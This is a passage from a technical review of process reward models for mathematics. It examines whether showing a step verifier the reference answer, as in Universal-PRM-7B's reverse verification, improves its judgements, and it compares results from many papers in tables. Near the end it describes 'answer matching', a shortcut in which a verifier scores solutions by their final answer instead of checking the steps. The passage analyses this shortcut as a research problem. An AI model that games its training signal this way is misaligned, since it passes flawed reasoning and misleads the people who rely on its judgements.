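| Universal-PRM-7B | no | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | yes | 74.3 | 74.6 |

The last three baselines started from the same model as Universal-PRM-7B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K was trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is the verifier Zhang and colleagues at Qwen released with their *Lessons* paper.

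In their main results, Tan and colleagues report that Universal-PRM-7B scored 74.3 on ProcessBench and 74.5 on UniversalBench, but they don't state whether it had the reference answers. The scores almost certainly come from the runs with the reference. The ProcessBench score matches the one in the ablation, and the seven category scores on UniversalBench average 74.56, which rounds to the ablation's 74.6. The main comparison is therefore uneven, because only Universal-PRM-7B had the answers.

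Without the reference, Universal-PRM-7B's lead over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on ProcessBench shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.2, which is effectively a tie. Even the larger lead comes almost entirely from the easiest problems. In the main results, Universal-PRM-7B scores 85.8 on GSM8K, compared with 82.4 for the Qwen verifier. It leads by only 0.1 points on each of the harder sets, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, so having the answer gave it no clear advantage there.

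Universal-PRM-7B has a larger lead on UniversalBench, and most of that lead remains without the reference. It beats the best baseline by 6.1 points with the reference and by 5.3 without it. With the reference, it came first in five of the seven categories. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B scored slightly higher on the AIME problems (60.0 to 59.5), and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K scored higher on the IMO problems (65.4 to 62.8).

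Part of Universal-PRM-7B's lead on UniversalBench probably comes from the benchmark's similarity to the model's training data. Both contain long solutions in which a model revises its work, and Tan's group divided both into steps in the same way, though they checked that no test problem appeared in training. UniversalBench also scores the steps after the first error. Universal-PRM-7B was trained on labels for such steps, while Zhang and colleagues at Qwen say they removed those steps from their training data. That may be why Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B falls behind the PRM800K verifier on UniversalBench despite leading it by 17 points on ProcessBench.

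### How much the reference contributed

Supplying the reference raised Universal-PRM-7B's score by 0.6 points on ProcessBench and 0.8 on UniversalBench. Tan and colleagues conclude that the verifier remains reliable without a reference and does better with one. The first claim is well supported, since removing the reference lowers the scores by less than a point. The evidence for the second is weaker. The scores are averages over three training runs with different random seeds, but the paper does not report how much the runs varied. With 3,400 solutions and an accuracy of about 74%, a single score has a standard error of roughly 0.75 points from the sampling of solutions alone. The comparison is more precise than that because both conditions were tested on the same solutions, but how much more precise depends on the individual results.

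The gain is also small compared with the gap between the verifier and the judge that produced its labels. The judge's soft labels scored 80.0 on UniversalBench, 6.2 points above the verifier without a reference. Supplying the reference closes 0.8 points of that gap. The judge was about ten times larger than the verifier, read each solution in full and voted many times, so access to the reference was only one of its advantages.

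The ablation changes only what the verifier receives at test time. To test whether training with the reference improves a verifier, the researchers would have to train a second one on the same labels with *p* = 0, and they report no such verifier. Reverse verification may therefore have contributed to the reference-free score of 73.7, or the verifier might have reached that score without ever receiving a reference in training.

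The nearest available comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues at Qwen. Like AURORA, they used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the labelling judge and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the starting model, with about 860,000 examples compared with AURORA's 690,000. Their verifier averaged 46.5 on ProcessBench, 27 points below Universal-PRM-7B without a reference. It was much too lenient, approving 99.0% of the sound GSM8K solutions but locating the error in only 44.0% of the flawed ones. A different cut-off might have partly corrected this leniency. AURORA also used more varied solutions, several judging prompts and soft labels, so the gap cannot be attributed to reverse verification.

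Later papers have compared other verifiers with the higher of Universal-PRM-7B's two ProcessBench scores, the one it gets when given the reference answer. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 74.3 alongside verifiers that take no reference, and does not mention the difference. The paper's method, ActPRM, uses a labelling model to mark only the solutions the verifier is uncertain about. It scored 75.0 on ProcessBench, and a version that started from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 76.0. These results are 0.7 and 1.7 points above the score listed for Universal-PRM-7B, and 1.3 and 2.3 points above its reference-free score.

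Duan and colleagues also estimate that labelling Universal-PRM-7B's training data took more than four billion generated tokens, and that ActPRM needed about a fifth as many. Zhang and colleagues report ProcessBench averages of 74.3 for the 4-billion-parameter version of GPRM and 75.8 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The smaller version matches the score Universal-PRM-7B gets when given the reference answer, although it has fewer parameters and doesn't have access to the answer.

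## How often and how much of the reference is shown

Tan and colleagues set the reference rate at *p* = 0.5 and report no comparison with other rates. The rate determines how much of the verifier's training in judging steps includes the reference. How much of the reference to show is a separate choice: the answer alone, a full worked solution or part of one.

### The random switch

The switch *α* follows a Bernoulli distribution, which is a coin toss with a chosen bias. Let ℓ₁ be the loss on a training example when the input includes the reference, and ℓ₀ the loss on the same example when it does not. The average over the coin toss is

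E[ℓ] = P(*α* = 1) × ℓ₁ + P(*α* = 0) × ℓ₀ = *p*ℓ₁ + (1 − *p*)ℓ₀

The toss does not depend on the problem, so the same weights apply to the average losses over the whole training set, *L*₁ and *L*₀:

*L* = *pL*₁ + (1 − *p*)*L*₀

A team might have references only for some problems, such as those with short numerical answers. If it showed the reference every time it had one, the verifier would never train on those problems without the reference.

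With 100,000 training examples, the rate divides the practice as follows:

| *p* | Examples with the reference | Examples without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | about 50,000 | about 50,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0 |

At *p* = 1 the verifier is never trained without the reference and *L*₀ drops out of the loss, so nothing in training would reveal it if the verifier scored badly without a reference. At *p* = 0 the verifier never gets the reference as input, but it still benefits indirectly because the judge that labelled the steps had the reference. At *p* = 0.5 the verifier is trained on both tasks, but only half of the examples train it to score without a reference.

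A team could avoid this halving by using every example twice, once with the reference and once without. The labels are the same both times, so this would take more computing time but need no more labelling.

The combined loss can also fall when the verifier has not improved at working without a reference. Suppose *L*₁ is 0.04 and *L*₀ is 0.08, which gives a combined loss of 0.06 at *p* = 0.5. If *L*₁ falls to 0.02 and *L*₀ stays the same, the combined loss falls to 0.05. Tracking the two losses separately would show that only *L*₁ improved.

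### One verifier, two skills

In infly's code, the input always indicates whether there is a reference, so a flexible model can learn to score each case differently. In the extreme case, the verifier behaves like two separate models, each minimising its own part of the loss. Then *p* doesn't affect the result, as long as it is strictly between 0 and 1 and there is enough data for both cases.

With squared error, the best score in each case is the average label given the available input:

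*R*₁ = E[*r* | question, reference, steps so far]

*R*₀ = E[*r* | question, steps so far]

For most mathematical problems, the question already determines the answer. A verifier with unlimited computing power could work out the $28 in the shop problem, and its two scores would be equal. The reference helps a real verifier by saving it work that it might get wrong. If the verifier relies on the reference, training does less to teach it to do that work.

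A real verifier also uses the same parameters with and without the reference, so practice in one case can affect the other. Checking 4 × 3 = 14 takes the same arithmetic whether or not the input includes the reference answer, $28, so a verifier that gets better at this with the reference should also get better without it. But learning to compare the last line with $28 helps only when the input includes the reference.

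Whether training with references helps a verifier judge steps without them matters most to teams that will run it without references. If a share *q* of the verifier's future inputs will include a reference, its loss in use is *qL*₁ + (1 − *q*)*L*₀, where *L*₁ and *L*₀ are its losses with and without one. The natural starting point is to show the reference in the same share of training examples, *p* = *q*. For a verifier that will only judge new questions, *q* is 0, so showing it references in training makes sense only if this improves its judgments without them.

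### Measuring transfer

To measure transfer, a team could train three verifiers from the same starting model and test all of them without references:

| Verifier | Examples with the reference | Examples without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Half-size control | 0 | the same 50,000 |
| Full-size control | 0 | all 100,000 |

If the mixed verifier beats the half-size control, training with the reference helped it judge steps without one, though that could be because it trained on more problems and labels. If it also beats the full-size control, showing the reference on half of the examples was better than hiding it on all of them. The differences may be under a point, so the team would need to train each verifier several times.

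Tan and colleagues compare one mixed verifier with and without references. This comparison does not measure transfer, since a verifier that ignored the reference would show no difference.

If a verifier gives steps nearly the same scores with and without the reference, its error without the reference can be only slightly larger than its error with it. Let *e*₁ and *e*₀ be the verifier's root-mean-square errors with and without the reference, and *d* the root-mean-square difference between its two scores for the same steps. Then *e*₀ ≤ *e*₁ + *d*. If the error with the reference is 0.20 and *d* is 0.05, the error without it is at most 0.25. Calculating *d* would require the individual scores, because a benchmark average can stay the same while many scores move in opposite directions.

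*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related bound for solvers, the models that write solutions. Let *s*ₕ be a solver's success rate with a hint and *s* its success rate without one. For each correct solution written with the hint, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the hint made it, and call the average *ρ*. This average equals ln(*s*ₕ/*s*) plus a term that cannot be negative, so

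*s* ≥ *s*ₕ × e^(−*ρ*)

If the model succeeds 80% of the time with the hint, a *ρ* of 0.5 guarantees a success rate of at least 49% without it, while a *ρ* of 3 guarantees only 4%. The guarantee is therefore stronger when the hint leads to solutions the model might have written anyway.

### Evidence from translation scoring

Models that score translations are more like step verifiers than solvers are, because they also judge somebody else's work. *UniTE* (2022) describes a single model that can score a translation against the source text, a reference translation or both. *Alibaba-Translate China's Submission for WMT 2022 Metrics Shared Task* (2022) divides its training examples equally among these three kinds of input. Two of the three include the reference, so the reference rate is fixed at two thirds.

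Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, compared a mixed model of this kind with one that had a reference in every training example. Both had 13 billion parameters and learned by squared error. When both received references in testing, the mixed model agreed slightly more often with human raters about which of two translations of the same passage was better:

| Test set | Always trained with the reference | Mixed |
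|---|---|---|
| English–German | 60.71% | 61.11% |
| Chinese–English, original references | 54.50% | 55.00% |
| Chinese–English, better references | 55.78% | 55.82% |
| English–Chinese | 56.16% | 57.02% |

Training without references therefore did not visibly harm scoring with them. In ranking whole translation systems, the mixed model was better on English–German but worse on English–Chinese (85.90% against 88.46%). Juraska and colleagues suggest that mixed training teaches a model to rely less on poor references. The Chinese–English results fit this explanation, since the mixed model led by 0.50 points with the original references, which were known to be poor, and by 0.04 with the better ones. But they trained each model only once, so chance could explain differences this small.

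The comparison tests whether practice without references helps a model that has references in use. Reverse verification for new questions depends on the opposite transfer, from practice with references to use without them. A reference translation is also more like a worked solution than a reference answer, because a sentence has many good translations, while a mathematical problem usually has one right result.

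### Evidence from solvers

Reverse verification depends on a model carrying over what it learns with the reference to work without it. Experiments with solvers have tested this kind of transfer, and the results have varied. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on hard problems in two versions, one plain and one with the opening of a correct solution. What the model learned with the openings carried over to the plain versions. The share of hard problems it solved at least once in eight attempts was about 13% higher than with training mixtures that added easier problems instead. Qu and colleagues attribute the transfer partly to the model's habit of going back over earlier reasoning, which brings it into similar situations with and without the opening.

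In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) found no such benefit in a small experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model. Yang tried five ways of supplying the physical set-up during training for physics problems that the model almost never solved. This help changed the model's behaviour during training, but Yang could not show any improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems.

A solver that always sees the solution in training, the equivalent of *p* = 1 for a verifier, can fail without it. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) simulated problems that each require a short series of decisions. A model that always had the full solution in training learned to use the final answer it contained, and its accuracy fell to 1%, the level of chance, when the researchers removed the solution.

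These results are only loosely relevant to choosing *p* for a verifier. A solver that fails every attempt at a problem gets the same reward each time and learns nothing, so a hint can help by producing a first success. A verifier has a label for every step, so it can learn from hard problems without a reference. A solver can also get the full reward by copying the final answer, whereas a verifier shown the answer must still score each step, and a matching final answer doesn't determine the scores of earlier steps.

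### The answer, a clean solution or a full trace

Tan and colleagues do not compare final answers with worked solutions as references. The next three studies all train solvers and vary how much of a solution is available during training. Their results can show whether more material reliably gives a better training signal, but not which kind of reference is best for a step verifier or how much it would help.

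*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) tested six versions of the reference on the same problems. The method uses two copies of one model, a student and a teacher. The student attempts a problem without help. The teacher, whose parameters stay fixed, may receive a reference. At each point in the student's attempt, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the student learns to match those probabilities.

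All six versions end with the same answer. The table shows how much each one improved Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, after 100 training steps. It also includes results for a teacher with no reference and a teacher with the answer to a different problem.

| Teacher's reference | Mean length (tokens) | Gain in accuracy (points) | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.80 | 3 |
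| Answer to another problem | 13 | 1.67 | 3 |
| Correct answer only | 13 | 2.41 | 4 |
| Central method | 76 | 2.15 | 1 |
| Key points in order | 284 | 2.80 | 1 |
| Clean solution | 526 | 3.10 | 3 |
| Narrative summary | 841 | 2.54 | 1 |
| Full trace | 4,916 | 2.38 | 4 |

Most of the gain came without any reference. The teacher ran in the model's "thinking" mode, meant for long reasoning, while the student practised short, direct answers, so the student could learn from the teacher even when neither had extra information. The clean solution added a further 1.30 points (95% interval 0.20 to 2.41), but this advantage was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six versions tested. The full trace, about nine times as long, added only 0.58 points.

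The content of the reference still mattered. When the researchers replaced the clean solution with one of similar length for a different problem, accuracy fell by about two points. Swapping the key points in the same way had the same effect. They ran each test only once.

The ranking was different for a second model, SmolLM3-3B. When the model was tested in thinking mode, training with the full trace scored 2.0 points higher than reference-free training after 50 steps. When the model had to answer directly, training with the full trace scored 10.6 points lower than reference-free training. The best reference depended on the model and on whether it would be used in thinking mode or to answer directly.

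The teacher in this experiment is more like AURORA's labelling judge than its verifier, because it has the reference and supplies the training signal, while the student never receives the reference. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when the trained model itself has the reference in half of its examples. They do illustrate why a reference-free control is necessary, since without one the whole 3.10 points might have been attributed to the clean solution.

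### Revealing a solution gradually

Phan and colleagues adjust how much of the reference solution the solver sees for each problem. They divide the solution into *N* parts of roughly equal length and show none of them in the first round of training. After each round, they reveal one more part if all the solver's attempts at the problem failed, and hide one part if any attempt succeeded.

The help starts to shrink at a modest success rate. With *K* unaided attempts per round, a part is more likely to disappear than to appear once the solver's success rate exceeds 1 − 2^(−1/*K*), which is about 16% for four attempts.

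The solver also makes attempts without the hint in every round. The method keeps a hinted solution only if it earns a higher reward than every unaided attempt, and then trains the solver to produce that solution from the question alone. The reference helps find the solution but is not in the training input, whereas reverse verification keeps it there.

In the simulation, this method reached 99.5% on hard problems without hints, while ordinary reinforcement learning stayed at 0%. The reference solutions were deliberately wrong about three of the eight kinds of hard decision, and a model trained to imitate them reached only 12.8%. Keeping every hinted solution, including the wrong ones, did about as badly, so the gradual schedule depended on a reliable way to reject bad solutions.

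The benefit was smaller for a 3-billion-parameter language model, which averaged 26.8% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 19.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 21.8% for the best other method using hints or example solutions. The methods differ in several ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the schedule. In a more informative direct comparison, a model trained with full hints quickly earned high rewards by giving very short answers, then did worse than the gradually helped model when tested without hints.

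The share of a solution revealed is a poor measure of how much the hint helps. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave solvers part of a worked solution at test time. Accuracy hardly changed until most of the solution was visible when they revealed it from the beginning, but it rose steadily when they hid random words throughout and gradually restored them. *KnowRL* (2026) reports sudden jumps when a hint supplies a key piece of knowledge, and finds that total length matters less. The steady rise is compatible with these jumps, since jumps at different points on different problems can average out to a smooth curve.

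A verifier may be able to use the opening of a solution immediately. The first half of candidate A, 4 × 3 = 12 and 2 × 5 = 10, is enough to expose both of B's errors, though it does not help with C's subtraction. A team could reveal more of the solution when the verifier's reference-free score was far from the label and less when it was close. This requires a worked solution, because a final answer such as $28 can't usefully be shown in part. With only final answers, a team can still vary how often the verifier receives the reference, for example by lowering *p* during training.

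### Matching the reference to the current step

A model given a long solution has to find the part that matters for the current step. *SAPD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the teacher only the matching step. As in the experiment with six versions, a student without the reference learns from the probabilities of a fixed teacher. But the *SAPD* student trains on the reference solutions instead of its own attempts, so the matching step is always known.

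The researchers compared this arrangement with two others, using a 4-billion-parameter model and three sets of contest problems:

| Teacher's reference | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching step | 65.28% | 48.06% | 30.28% | 47.87% |
| Another step from the same solution | 60.00% | 48.89% | 28.06% | 45.65% |
| Full solution | 60.00% | 44.72% | 30.27% | 45.00% |

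The untrained model averaged 46.11%, so only training with the matching step improved it. But training with the wrong step did slightly better on AIME 2025, and training with the full solution did equally well on HMMT. Wang and Liu's group also chose the best stage of each training run by its scores on these same contests, which makes small differences less reliable.

A full solution does not always do harm, either. Another method in the same comparison gave the teacher the full solution but trained the student on its own attempts. It averaged 47.50%, almost as much as the method that used the matching step.

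Step matching is harder for a verifier because the solution it judges is usually not the reference solution. A person or model first has to pair the steps of the two solutions, as SPARE's labelling judge does, and a valid alternative like D contains steps that match nothing in the reference. A verifier trained on closely matched steps might also learn to judge each line by comparing it with the reference line beside it, which it can't do when used without a reference.

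## What a reference adds to judging a step

Showing a verifier the reference answer is worthwhile only if it helps the verifier judge steps better. Methods that train a verifier that doesn't see the reference to imitate one that does also assume that the reference improves judgement. For most mathematical problems, the question already determines the answer, so the reference can help only by reducing the work the verifier has to do.

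### Information and computation

An ideal reasoner could work out the $28 unaided, so the reference adds no information, in Shannon's sense, about the step labels. By the data processing inequality, no calculation on the question can yield more information than the question contains.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure for observers with limited abilities, called predictive V-information. V is the set of predictors the observer can use. Let *H*ᵥ(*r* | input) be the lowest average value of −log₂(probability given to the true label) that any predictor in V can reach from that input. For a step verifier, the usable information that the reference *y*\* adds about the label *r* is

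*H*ᵥ(*r* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ) − *H*ᵥ(*r* | *x*, *y*\*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ)

Suppose the best available verifier gives every true label a probability of 0.5 without the reference and 0.8 with it. The two terms are then 1 bit and 0.32 bits, so the reference adds 0.68 bits for this verifier, though it would add none for the ideal reasoner. Unlike Shannon's measure, this one can increase through computation. A verifier can produce its own reference by solving the problem before judging the steps, but this takes extra computation and the answer may be wrong.

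The reference should therefore help most on problems the verifier cannot solve. A simple model of judging final answers makes this more precise. Suppose half of the answers are right, and a judge solves a share *s* of the problems and guesses on the rest. It is right (1 + *s*)/2 of the time. With the reference, it only has to compare two answers, which it does correctly with probability *c*. Its gain is

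*c* − (1 + *s*)/2

A judge that compares perfectly against the reference gains 5 points from it if the judge can solve 90% of the problems, and 40 points if it can solve 20%. A judge that compares poorly gains little, no matter how few problems it can solve.

The argument assumes only one right answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tests what happens without that assumption. On questions with one correct answer, the reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on right and wrong outputs) from 0.645 to 0.919. But an article has many acceptable summaries. A judge of summaries reached 0.769 with the original article, but lost most of the article's benefit when it also received a human-written summary. A worked solution is also only one of many, so the same danger applies to candidate D.

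### Judging final answers

For *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one right and one wrong response. At least two people checked every response. Twelve language models then judged the responses with and without the reference answer. The table shows the accuracy of six of these models; the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

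| Judge | With reference | Without reference | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 93.80% | 80.15% | 13.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.00% | 75.75% | 18.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.10% | 62.10% | 19.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.25% | 75.00% | 8.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.95% | 55.35% | 5.60 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.15% | 44.50% | −0.35 |

As predicted, the weaker of the three Qwen models gain more from the reference. The simple model implies that the largest Qwen model solves about 60% of the problems and the smallest about 24%. The smallest would have gained nearly 32 points if it had compared answers as well as the largest does.

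The Llama models show the opposite pattern, because the smaller ones are also poor at comparing. The reference doesn't help the 1-billion-parameter model, which does worse than chance with or without it. Comparing answers can be difficult. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected correct answers that listed several values in a different order from the reference or left an expression unsimplified.

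VerifyBench tests the prediction only indirectly, because it compares stronger and weaker models rather than easier and harder problems. It also measures how well models verify final answers, not individual steps.

### Judging partial solutions

A reference answer mainly saves a judge the work of solving the whole problem. Checking a step usually takes less work than that, so the reference should save a step verifier less work than it saves a judge of final answers. This may be why Universal-PRM-7B gained less than a point from having the reference. The answer can also distract the verifier from an early mistake. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives a judge the known answer to a physics problem, asks for the first wrong step, and warns that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a wrong step.

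A worked solution can save the judge more checking than a final answer alone because it includes intermediate results. In *Cliff* (2026), a judge with a correct reference solution gave more accurate verdicts and located the first error more precisely, while a deliberately wrong reference made both worse. With a verified reference, the judge's verdicts were more than 90% accurate, and its estimate of where the first error occurred was off by about three sentences on average.

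Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found that a worked solution helped models solve problems far more than it helped them recognise errors. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each model, they selected competition problems it had failed in all twelve attempts. In new attempts without help, the models succeeded at most 3% of the time. With the worked solution, they succeeded 41%, 64% and 59% of the time, respectively. A solution to a different problem made almost no difference.

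This supports the prediction for solving. Having the solution also reduced computation, shortening the models' average response from about 18,000 tokens to about 11,000 in a sample of problems. Some of that reduction came from copying. In a third of the improvements that a separate judge confirmed, the response closely followed the supplied solution.

The worked solution also helped the models recover from a mistake. The researchers cut flawed solutions just after an error and had the models continue. With the worked solution, the success rate rose from 48.5% to 74.5% for the smallest model, from 66.0% to 88.5% for the middle one, and from 63.0% to 88.5% for the largest.

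To test whether the models had recognised the errors, Qiu and Agarwal had two stronger models independently mark the first stretch containing a mistake in each solution. For each model size, they created 200 pairs of partial solutions, each made by cutting one solution at two points, before both marks and after both. The model being tested could reason at length but was told not to solve the full problem, and had to end by saying whether an error was visible.

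| Model | Worked solution supplied | Sound partial solutions accepted | Flawed partial solutions flagged | Both judgements right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | no | 56.0% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | yes | 65.0% | 25.5% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | no | 78.5% | 14.5% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | yes | 82.0% | 13.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 86.0% | 18.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 89.0% | 16.5% | 12.5% |

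All three models missed most of the errors even when they had a correct solution to compare with. The two larger models flagged slightly fewer flawed solutions with the reference than without it, a drop of only three or four out of 200. The 95% interval for the difference in the share of pairs judged correctly included zero at every model size. The average of the first two accuracies clearly improved only for the smallest model, from 39.5% to 45.2%, which is still below the 50% it would have scored by accepting every solution. About a fifth of the smallest model's responses had no readable verdict and counted as wrong, which lowered its scores both with and without the reference.

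A smaller test on 50 pairs of MATH solutions also found no clear improvement. The share of pairs judged correctly rose from 12% to 22% for the smallest model, but fell from 18% to 16% for the middle one and from 24% to 12% for the largest. The interval for each change again included zero.

A model can use a worked solution to finish a problem without identifying the error in an earlier step. If it has candidate A as a reference and has to continue from B's first line, 4 × 3 = 14, it can write out A's steps and reach $28 correctly. Qiu and Agarwal counted a recovery as successful if the model repaired the error or abandoned it, and a model can abandon an error without identifying it.

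The error-recognition test gave each model problems it had solved in some but not all of its twelve attempts. This left out the problems the model could not solve, where the reference should help most. This omission cannot fully explain the result, because the recovery test drew on the same range of problems and showed gains of 22 to 26 points. A more important limitation is that these small models were not specifically trained to judge steps. Training with step labels, as in reverse verification, might teach a verifier to make better use of the reference.

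### Written judgements and shifts in probability

A model can also judge a solution without writing anything. Some training methods compare the probabilities it assigns to the next token with and without a reference, and treat the difference as feedback on the solution. For the token *yₜ* that the solver actually wrote, the shift is

Δₜ = ln *P*(*yₜ* | problem, reference, text so far) − ln *P*(*yₜ* | problem, text so far)

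A negative Δₜ means the reference made the solver's token less likely. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such shifts reveal errors. It measured Δₜ and how much the reference changed the whole set of probabilities. It then subtracted from each measurement the effect of a reference for a different problem, because any solution-like text can alter a model's predictions.

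If the reference exposes B's first error, the model should assign more probability to "Wait" and less to "2 × 5" just after 4 × 3 = 14. The researchers compared the 20 tokens after the first error with similar stretches after sound sentences earlier in the same solution. They then repeated the measurement with a critique in place of the reference. A critique quotes the sentences its writer considers wrong and explains the mistakes. The writer had access to the reference solution.

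The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more the probabilities changed after an error than after sound sentences. A value near zero means errors made no difference. The models read their own solutions.

| Model | Additional text | Logic puzzles | Easier mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | reference solution | −0.17 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | its own critique | +0.16 | +0.25 | +0.18 |
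| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5.2's critique | +0.75 | +0.99 | +0.78 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | reference solution | +0.09 | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | its own critique | +0.47 | +0.54 | +0.40 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | GPT-5.2's critique | +0.76 | +0.96 | +1.20 |

With the reference, the probabilities barely reacted at the errors, whereas with GPT-5.2's critiques they reacted clearly and moved away from what the solver had written. On the logic puzzles, with critiques, a word of self-correction such as "Wait" became Qwen's most likely next token at 23.9% of the positions examined after errors, compared with 7.7% after sound sentences. With the reference, this happened at 4.9% of positions in both cases. On ProcessBench, where people had labelled the errors, critiques produced reactions of 1.25 and 0.80 for two models, while references produced 0.18 and 0.27.

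A written judgement and a shift in probabilities can disagree because next-token probabilities predict how a text will continue, and a flawed solution usually continues from its mistake. After 4 × 3 = 14, a line that uses 14 may well be the best prediction, even if the model would label the step wrong when prompted to judge it. The shift also measures only the change the reference makes. If a model gives "14" a probability of 1% both with and without the reference, Δₜ is zero, even though the token is unlikely.

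Writing a critique also allows more computation than assigning probabilities. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error is a search. A model that writes a critique can compare one line with the reference, note the result and use it in the next comparison. A model that only assigns probabilities does a limited amount of computation at each token and is not asked to look for a mistake. In terms of the information argument, a critique computed from the problem, the reference and the candidate can be more usable than those three texts alone.

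The researchers also checked where the critics found errors. GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence within five sentences of a real error in 57% to 67% of the flawed solutions, depending on the task. Qwen3-8B did so in 22% to 27%, and Qwen3-1.7B, judging its own solutions, in 18% to 21%. The prompt made the test easier because it stated that the final answer was wrong and allowed critics to name up to five places. In a solution of 500 sentences, about the usual length here, at least one of five scattered guesses would fall within five sentences of a particular error about 11% of the time, and more often if there were several errors. The smallest model's results are therefore only weak evidence that it can find its own mistakes.

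Every critic had the reference, so the experiment shows that written critiques reveal more than probability shifts do, but it doesn't show whether the reference improved the critiques. Qiu and Agarwal compared written verdicts with and without a worked solution and found no reliable improvement. Their models also had a harder task than those critics, because the prompt did not state that a partial solution contained an error.

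Universal-PRM-7B also scores steps without generating text, but it learned to do so from labelled examples. Maniparambil and colleagues did not train the models in their main experiments this way, and they note that earlier work had trained a classifier to locate mistakes without generating text. Their result therefore does not rule out a verifier that outputs only a number and uses the reference well.

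The final answer alone was more useful than the full reference solution for judging whole solutions. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate right solutions from wrong ones using the probability shifts, and scored it by how often it ranked a right solution above a wrong one, where chance is 50%. When Qwen3-1.7B had only the final answer, the classifier scored 69% and 75% on the two sets of mathematics problems. When it had the full reference solution, which also contains the answer, the scores were 57% and 58%. A short answer may be easier to compare with a candidate's last line.

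### Scoring by likeness to a reference solution

A judge can also score a step by how closely it follows the reference solution. *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to prepare a solver for reinforcement learning on problems it almost never solves. Only the judge model receives the reference solution. It rates the solver's work from 1 to 5, and the researchers convert this rating to a score between 0 and 1.

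One version of the method rates the complete solution, and another rates it after every section. In the second version, each section after the first receives the change in score, *sₜ* − *sₜ*₋₁. The first section receives *s*₁ − *s*_T, where *s*_T is the score of the finished solution.

Under the step-rating prompt, the judge must extract two to six checkpoints from the reference solution and decide which ones the step supports or contradicts. A different approach counts only if it "explicitly supports the same necessary intermediate claims". With candidate A as the reference, the checkpoints could be 12 for the pens, 10 for the notebooks, 22 in total and 28 in change. D's first line, 50 − 12 = 38, uses the 12, but 38 matches no checkpoint and D never calculates the total of 22. A strict judge might therefore give this valid line a low rating.

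B's third line reaches 22, so it could earn a higher rating than D's first line despite building on two errors. The ratings depend largely on how the judge interprets "necessary". If the judge recognises that a solution doesn't need the total, it can leave 22 off the list and accept D's method.

The reward formula makes the signal reflect correctness even less. If D scores 0.5 after its first line and 1 after its second, the first line earns −0.5 and the second +0.5. The formula penalises even a valid opening whenever the solution ends up closer to the reference than it began. Xiang and colleagues accept imprecise rewards because this stage just prepares the solver for ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct final answers.

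The researchers also tested how much the judge depended on the reference. They counted a mistake when a wrong solution received a 4 or 5, or a right one received 3 or less, and averaged the two error rates. These are the results for mathematics:

| Judge | Correct reference | No reference | Reference for another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.6% | 48.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.8% | 39.2% | 50.4% |
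| Qwen3-8B | 18.8% | 36.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.2% | 38.5% | 50.2% |

As in VerifyBench, the smallest judge was too weak to benefit, while the others improved greatly. But on programming problems, Qwen3-4B's error rate was higher with the correct reference (9.7%) than without one (8.2%). Correct programs can look very different, and a judge can check a program by tracing what it does with a given input.

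These error rates are for complete solutions, so they do not show that the judge rates individual steps well. The training results allow a rough comparison between rating sections and rating complete solutions. After the later stage of ordinary reinforcement learning, both versions scored higher on all four sets of contest problems than a solver trained only with final-answer rewards. Rating sections did better than rating complete solutions on AIME 2026, 63.4% against 61.7%, and worse on the other three sets.

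## How training can reward matching the answer instead of checking the steps

A verifier that has the reference answer can lower its training loss without checking any of the steps. It can score a solution by whether the result matches the reference. This shortcut, called answer matching, gives the right overall verdict on most solutions, but it fails on those like candidate B, which reach the right result through a wrong step.

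### What matching earns and what it misses

Take 1,000 invented solutions:

| Kind of solution | Number | Verdict from answer matching | Verdict correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 540 | accept | yes |
| Right answer, flawed working | 60 | accept | no |
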